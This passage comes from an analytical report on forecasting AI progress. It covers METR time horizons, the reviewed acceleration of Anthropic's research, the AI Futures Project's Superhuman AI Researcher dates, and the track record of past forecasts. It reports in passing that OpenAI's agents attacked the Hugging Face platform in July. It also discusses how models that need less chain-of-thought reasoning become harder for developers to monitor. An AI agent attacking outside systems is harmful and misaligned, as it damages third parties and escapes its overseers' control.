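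### A constant gap or a widening one

A constant gap, measured as a ratio, delays every projected date by the same amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, performance at work would trail the benchmark projection by about 20 months. A factor of 15 would give a delay of about 16 months. An analyst could keep the trend from METR's chart and shift the dates later.

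If the gap is widening, horizons at work have a longer doubling time and the delay grows with the length of the forecast. The table starts from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026 and assumes that the benchmark projection keeps doubling every four months:

| Doubling time at work | 80% horizon at work reaches 8 hours | Gap in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2028 | 33 times |
| 8 months | January 2030 | 264 times |
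| 19 months | July 2034 | about 880 times |

The slowest rate, a doubling time of 19 months, comes from applying the same success curve to OpenAI's March figures. The 80% horizon was 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes seven months later. This estimate is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data, because both horizons are far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks used to calculate them. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the doubling time would be 8 months. At 12%, the 80% horizon would have shrunk slightly over the seven months. Naam's monthly series should be less sensitive to a single percentage point, but it covers only four months, which is a short time to establish a trend.

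The 50% horizon is better supported because it is closer to the tasks that OpenAI measured. It rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. Changing the same March figure by one point puts the doubling time between 4.3 and 5.9 months. At a 50% success rate, agents at OpenAI seem to have improved nearly as fast as models on METR's tests, while at 80% they may have improved much more slowly. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite these records.

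One explanation is that agents have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Better planning helps with a six-hour task, but a vague request or a broken tool can spoil even a ten-minute one. If so, forecasts for supervised work, where a person can catch failures, can follow the benchmark trend fairly closely, with a delay. Forecasts for unsupervised work need a slower trend, and analysts should show results for several doubling times.

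OpenAI could test this by keeping a random sample of real requests from one month and giving the same ones to each new model, with the original files and tools. This would keep the mix of tasks fixed, and experts could time some of them to determine how OpenAI's hours compare with METR's. Regulators who want companies to report on automated research could ask for such a sample, along with the share of outcomes that the company could not classify.

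The factor of 33 comes from research work inside an AI company, so an analyst shouldn't apply it to the minister's question about cyberattacks. Much of an attacker's work is as easy to verify as a benchmark task, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But mistakes on a defended network have consequences that few tests include. The gap could therefore be smaller or larger than at OpenAI, and measuring it would take trials on networks where defenders are watching and can shut the agent out.

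## Judging whether the trend will hold

Every projection so far assumes that progress will continue at some rate measured in the past. METR's Becker defends this assumption as a default in a talk, according to a summary published by AI Engineer, a conference series. He argues that straight lines on logarithmic charts have persisted while AI systems changed greatly in scale. He allows that slower growth in inputs could flatten the line, and that an advance as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could steepen it.

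To judge how likely the trend is to break, an analyst can list the inputs that drive it and ask whether each can keep growing until the forecast date. The main inputs are compute, money, algorithms, data, researchers, and the help that AI gives those researchers. The trend can stay exponential only if these inputs keep growing. If developers held spending at its current level, progress would slow.

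### Which causes can keep growing

In the capability formula from Ho and colleagues, growth in training compute accounts for about half of each year's gain. Bengio and colleagues thought compute could increase 125-fold by 2030. At fivefold growth a year, it would reach that level in three years. If the increase were spread over five years, compute would grow 2.6-fold a year, and the formula's doubling time for time horizons would lengthen from about 4 months to 4.9. After two years, horizons would be a little less than half as long as on the faster path. That difference is smaller than the one between METR's fastest and slowest doubling times, though the formula probably understates the slowdown. Data centres and power connections take a long time to build, so an analyst can check much of the compute supply for the next year or two against current construction.

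Money for compute comes from revenue and investors. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in 2026 to date. Total growth could have risen this way even if neither of the two main companies sped up. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rises as Anthropic's share of revenue increases. If the two started with equal revenue, combined revenue would grow 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

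Tenfold annual revenue growth can't last long. A company with revenue of $50 billion would reach $50 trillion in three years, close to half of the world's annual output. Investors can cover a revenue shortfall for a while. In November, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But funding can disappear faster than supplies of chips or power, because investors can change their minds within weeks.

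The supply of training data is harder to assess. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, increasing compute fivefold each year requires 2.2 times as much text each year, or 11 times as much after three years. People don't write new text at that rate. Developers can repeat text, generate it with models, or move compute to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more text.

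That move to reinforcement learning may have produced a temporary burst of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Compute for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total compute only while its share is rising. If total compute grows fivefold a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in a year, compute for it grows 50-fold. If the share rises from 10% to 50% the next year, it grows 25-fold. After that the share can at most double, so growth soon falls back to fivefold. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year, but the predicted period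 also includes 2027.

### Abilities that have no trend yet

An analyst can't extrapolate an ability on which every model scores zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do, or does very poorly, he would reason from the difficulty of the task: how much computation the human brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and what resources it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

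His case rests partly on old forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of the AI of the day. An influential study from 2013 assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, and deep learning removed that limit. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models could affect 20% of work, measured by wages, and that automation would be profitable for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Automation would cut costs on those tasks by about 15%, which raises their productivity by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. If later systems could affect 40% of work and automation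 were profitable for 80% of it, the same calculation would give 5.6%. The result depends mostly on the list of tasks AI could affect, which was based on what models could do in 2023.

Erdil's own estimate starts from the brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. Developers already train models with more than that, so he concludes that they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He assumes that the number needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude in between. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a 16% to 20% chance of success. Erdil rounds this to 20% and halves it to allow for errors in the model. His estimate for human-level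 AI by 2030 is therefore 10%, though he thinks the true figure is higher.

Events since March 2025 support part of the argument. Scores on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, jumped from zero to complete success between two models, so there was no trend to extend. But judging the task's difficulty didn't work either, because the Institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Erdil also expected AI to master scientific reasoning before perception and movement. METR's results fit this, since time horizons are much shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. However, an extrapolator would probably have made the same forecast, because AI was very poor at robotics, as Erdil noted at the time.

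Extrapolation was too cautious even for software, where it should work best. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025, and METR's original doubling time of seven months would put the time horizon at 13 hours in September 2026. The reported figure is about a working week, though it was measured on a changed set of tasks.

Erdil's probability for 2030 can't be tested yet, and it is too coarse for a forecast of one to three years. His questions about data and feedback are more useful. In the minister's case, a program can check at once whether an exploit works, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. Hiding from alert human defenders is harder to practise because it requires defenders or a good simulation of them. An analyst should therefore expect the ability to hide to lag behind the ability to write exploits, even if current tests measure neither.

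### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

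*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute by type of training, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff also did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

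METR's estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 changes a good deal with the method:

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make growth since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case adding those companies' models distorts the comparison. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 makes a large difference to a forecast. If an index had been rising by 15 points a year, two years at 1.4 times that pace would add 42 points,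 and two years at 1.9 times would add 57. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, that 15-point gap means the two time-horizon forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, and so did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the work.

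Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists among the removed material estimates of how much training had accelerated, the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster.

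The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's record with Anthropic is some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) told the company that its staff survey was weak evidence about research automation, and that its risk report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. But the evidence is difficult even for an independent reviewer, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

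### Other explanations for the acceleration

A faster pace of progress might last, fade or accelerate further, depending on its cause. Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up that OpenAI had earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. If large-scale training of reasoning explains both jumps, Anthropic's new pace could continue without getting faster. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of October 2026, by which time METR thought AI's help was the main cause.

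According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute, because companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case for experiments with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

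pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, including work by AI. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He estimates that in that case AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The incentive doesn't show how much compute Anthropic actually bought, and the redacted breakdown of progress would help settle the matter.

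Part of this dispute is about what "share" means. Suppose labour and research compute both doubled, and AI supplied all the extra labour. Without AI, the formula gives a pace of 1.37 instead of 2, so AI accounts for 63% of the gain. Without the extra compute, the pace would be 1.46, so compute accounts for 54%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit AI with the whole gain. A forecaster can avoid the dispute by asking which input is likely to stop growing first.

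### How much does AI help researchers?

Greenblatt's formula also lets analysts compare several claims about AI's help on one scale. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain in labour as one where the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and going without it but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models helped that much.

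Kwa (2026), of METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line is as good and concise as before, he calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

At OpenAI, researchers answered a question about trade-offs. To keep coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, OpenAI reports. If 60% of the staff with agents can do the work of the whole team without them, the agents multiply labour by 1.7. The last column of the table holds research compute fixed:

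| Evidence | Labour multiplied by | Pace multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trade-off question | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's calculation from code | More than 2 | More than 1.4 |
| The claim that Redwood doubts | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's informal staff polls, October | 12 | 3.9 |

The pace in the last row exceeds even the threefold pace that wouldn't surprise METR. One person's speed on their own work doesn't carry over to the whole company, which is one reason METR gave the polls little weight. In answer to a separate question, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of team compute for the agents, which implies a pace only 1.2 times as fast. These answers are about OpenAI, so they don't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they suggest that an 80% share of a doubled pace is towards the high end of the evidence.

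Help from AI makes progress accelerate only if that help keeps growing. Suppose every doubling of the time horizon raises the labour multiplier by 20%. By the formula, the pace then rises by about 10%, and each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. This gives the faster-than-exponential path calculated earlier, which reaches a work-year horizon in January 2028 instead of September. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each doubling also needed 20% more labour than the last, the two effects would cancel and the trend would stay exponential.

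### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the *AI 2027* team's forecasts earlier, five days after METR published its assessment. The team now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

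They derive from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They then use several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
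| Growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on METR's conclusions or the industry's self-reported figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. The results also depend on the starting value for how much AI alone speeds up progress, which is 1.2 times if Anthropic's overall speed-up is 1.4 times and AI's share is 50%, but 2.4 times if those figures are three times and 80%. The published dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

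The last method is the most fragile. Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times and kept only the runs with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Before METR's assessment, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Keeping only those runs treats the 1.7 as certain, although METR itself is unsure. An analyst who started at 4%, and thought METR's conclusion five times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were not, would end at 17%. To reach 51%, the analyst would have to think the conclusion 25 times as likely.

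The surprise may mean that the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues look for errors in it. Agents at OpenAI still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. Governments should prepare for the serious possibility of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but the evidence is too narrow to make it the central forecast.

### Models the public can't see

METR's figure of 1.9 depends partly on models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. None was public when METR published its assessment on 5 November, so the oldest had gone unreleased for at least three months after training. At 15 to 29 index points a year, three months of progress amounts to roughly four to seven points, or about one doubling of the time horizon.

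The delay between building a model and releasing it affects the slope of a public trend only if the delay changes. If developers held models for two months at the start of a year and eight months at the end, the public would see only six months of progress that year. Progress would appear to have halved even though it hadn't slowed inside the companies, and the trend would jump when they released the models they had held back. An analyst who sees the public trend flatten should first check whether developers are waiting longer to release models.

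Developers can also use the same model more heavily than outside testers do. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Performance under the limit of $1,000 per attempt in the minister's question may be a poor guide to what a developer's own agents can do.

Company reports don't fully close the gap. KSL reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Governments could ask developers to share confidentially the scores of their best internal models and the date each finished training. Rules about internal use should rely on those dates, while rules for products sold to the public can rely on release dates.

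### When policy changes the trend

A forecast of fast AI progress may turn out wrong because governments or companies believe it and slow development in response. Such forecasts are among the reasons people give for a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for an industry-wide pause. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

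The effect of a pause depends on what stops. If all research stops for three months, every projected date moves three months later. If developers only stop increasing training compute and keep improving their methods, the formula from Ho and colleagues implies a loss of about 1.4 months of progress. They may recover some of that with a larger training run afterwards, because new chips keep arriving during the pause. A pause at one company delays the frontier even less if a rival is equally advanced.

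Tadepalli thinks his results favour rules that restrict research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute would cut the pace of software progress by 27%, so a strict rule would slow progress without stopping it. A rule that only delayed releases would flatten the trend in publicly released systems without changing the trend in internal ones. Incidents can also change what researchers work on. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the company responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. Some of that increase came from researchers who moved from other work.

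A forecast should therefore state the policy it assumes. In an invented example, an analyst tells the minister that the cyber threshold has an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2027 if developers carry on as now, and a 60% chance if they agree to a six-month pause. If the chance of such a pause is 25%, the overall forecast is 75%. Publishing all these figures shows the minister how much a pause would lower the chance, and lets anyone who later checks the forecast use the figure for the policy that governments and companies adopted.

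## How past extrapolations have turned out

Enough AI forecasts have reached their target dates for researchers to check how well extrapolation has worked. Since 2022, test scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Predictions of what higher scores would mean in practice have a more mixed record.

### How to grade a forecast

A forecast can be graded only if it specifies a quantity, a date and a source that will settle the answer. It should also specify what happens if the measure changes. For example, METR gives time horizons on its original tasks only for models up to November 2025, so a forecast of 2026 values on that scale can be checked only approximately.

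The grader then compares the forecast with a simple rule, usually that nothing will change or that the last trend will continue. These rules can be hard to beat. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). So far 38 of its 172 questions have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow changes, but assuming no change would have predicted AI test scores very badly.

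For a forecast given as a probability, a common measure is the Brier score:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70%, and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%.

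Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom had some experience in AI. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, where lower is better. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. However, three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and OpenAI decides its own ratings. A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median forecast of 40% but could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

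A fair record includes forecasts like that one and forecasts that haven't come due, such as those on the tournament's other 134 questions. Forecasters who grade themselves can choose which predictions to revisit, so a record is more convincing if somebody fixed the full list in advance.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Four of the tournament's resolved questions were about AI results. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened:

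| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, especially the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so the AI results alone don't show that they understood the technology better.

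More recent AI forecasts have also underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. Several of these predictions come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*).

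| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
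| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster was further off. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath in 2026 probably explain a little of the 94%, but models had passed Todd's forecast before then.

Forecasts of time horizons depended mostly on the choice of trend. METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives 2.2 hours at the end of 2026, while doubling every 131 days gives 6.2 hours. The typical forecast, three hours, was nearer the slow trend, and Todd's, six hours, was close to the fast one. Todd considers his forecast on track, and GPT-6 Astra may already have passed it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If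 Astra's time horizon of a working week is a 50% horizon, that ratio gives an 80% horizon of about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a wider ratio of about ten to one, which would give Astra only four hours.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the earlier trend and the faster one. An analyst would do better to publish both trends with a probability for each, because the halfway figure is wrong whichever one continues. He also underrated how quickly low scores can rise when they grow by a steady multiple.

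Todd judges that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. When they predicted an event within six months, allowing six to 18 months would have worked well. That error is small for a six-month forecast, but if it grows in proportion to the forecast's length, an ability that a leader promises in two years could take six. That range is too wide to be useful to someone drafting a law.

The largest forecasting error was in maths. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although confirming the proof could take years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of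 AI forecasts, had called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

### One-year forecasts

The 421 people in the 2025 survey did better. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column divides the rise they expected by the rise that happened, so 100% would be exactly right:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Expected rise / actual rise |
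|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Some of these forecasts look more accurate than they were because of the starting values used. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%, but the survey's organisers updated the figures only after some people had answered. When measured from 71.7%, the rise that forecasters expected in the SWE-bench score was nearly twice the actual rise. This is one of the few clear cases of a benchmark score improving more slowly than people expected.

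Of the five benchmarks, respondents most underestimated scores on Cybench, the one closest to the minister's question. Epoch AI concludes from the written explanations that some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and that others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. The second group confused models' capabilities with the results developers would publish.

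Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected the share to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* attaches dates to many measurable events, so graders can compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they added that a preliminary analysis gave about 75%. If both figures are averages since the scenario came out in April 2025, progress in the first half of 2026 ran at about 90% of the predicted pace.

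The averaging method affects the result as much as the later revision does. Averages over categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the category averages a better guide.

The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. It also predicted that OpenAI would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, which happened in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

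The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, but that graph contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the underlying model. The published forecast should be judged by the first figure, since readers could rely only on the curve they saw. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether to use the model again.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also found AI's help to researchers behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025. By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* interprets METR's later assessment of Anthropic as putting the company several months ahead of the scenario. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3,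 so Greenblatt's forecast isn't clearly wrong yet.

The team's expected dates have moved in both directions. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In November, the team moved its forecasts earlier again. Part of the gap between the scenario and the February medians exists because the scenario described the course of events the team thought most likely, which can be earlier than the median, and not because the team changed its mind.

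### Two projections of time horizons

METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, projected when models would be able to complete tasks that take humans one work-month (167 hours) with a 50% success rate. Its central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. If growth followed the 2024–2025 trend instead, the paper gave a 50% chance that models would reach this level in 2027 or early 2028. METR had much less confidence in this faster trend, which was based on only six models.

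Models have not yet reached a work-month, but a grader can check progress along the way. The paper's simplest projection starts from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 and doubles every 218 days. A work-month is eight doublings above 39 minutes, so reaching it in the middle of 2027 or soon after means a doubling about every four months. The two trends give:

| Model | Doubling every 218 days | Doubling every four months | Reported horizon |
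|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours (3.6 on METR's newer tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 hours | 7.4 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 4.9 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |

By September 2026 the slow trend was too low by a factor of eight, or three doublings. The fast trend was too low by 0.7 doublings, and single models often differ from the trend line by about that much. The last row relies on a press report and a changed set of tasks, but January's change of tasks moved values by far less than a factor of eight.

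A work-month is only two doublings from 40 hours, so models will probably reach it in 2027, before METR's 80% interval begins. METR had warned that the interval didn't allow for changes in the growth rate, and had judged that training models to act as agents was more likely to speed up the trend than slow it. METR was therefore right about which way the interval was likely to be wrong, but readers who quoted only the interval missed that warning.

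A narrower forecast concerns what models can do without writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). Developers read the CoT to see what a model is planning, so a model that needs less of it is harder to monitor. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that the 50% horizon without CoT could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the new model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

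That estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the study's 37 benchmarks. This left too few hard tasks to fit a good curve, and the resulting estimate was 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which cut the estimate to 19 minutes. Other assumptions of this kind give estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks that no longer separate easy questions from hard ones gives 9 minutes.

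All of these are above 7 minutes, so models probably passed the predicted value more than a year early, but by an unknown margin. The horizons alone don't prove that Astra improved on GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5's estimate of 3 minutes has an interval from under a minute to 62 minutes. The raw scores are better evidence, since Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

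### Errors in what the trend meant

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about its practical consequences. In spring 2025, people on social media used METR's chart to claim that AI would do a reasonable job "within 12 months" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. Marcus correctly rejected this claim in *The latest AI scaling graph*. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks of the company's researchers on their own, although time horizons on METR's tests had grown faster than METR's main trend predicted.

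Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar point about people who took METR's study as proof of AGI within five years. It also said the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That claim has held up less well, because the trend it relied on turned out to be too slow.

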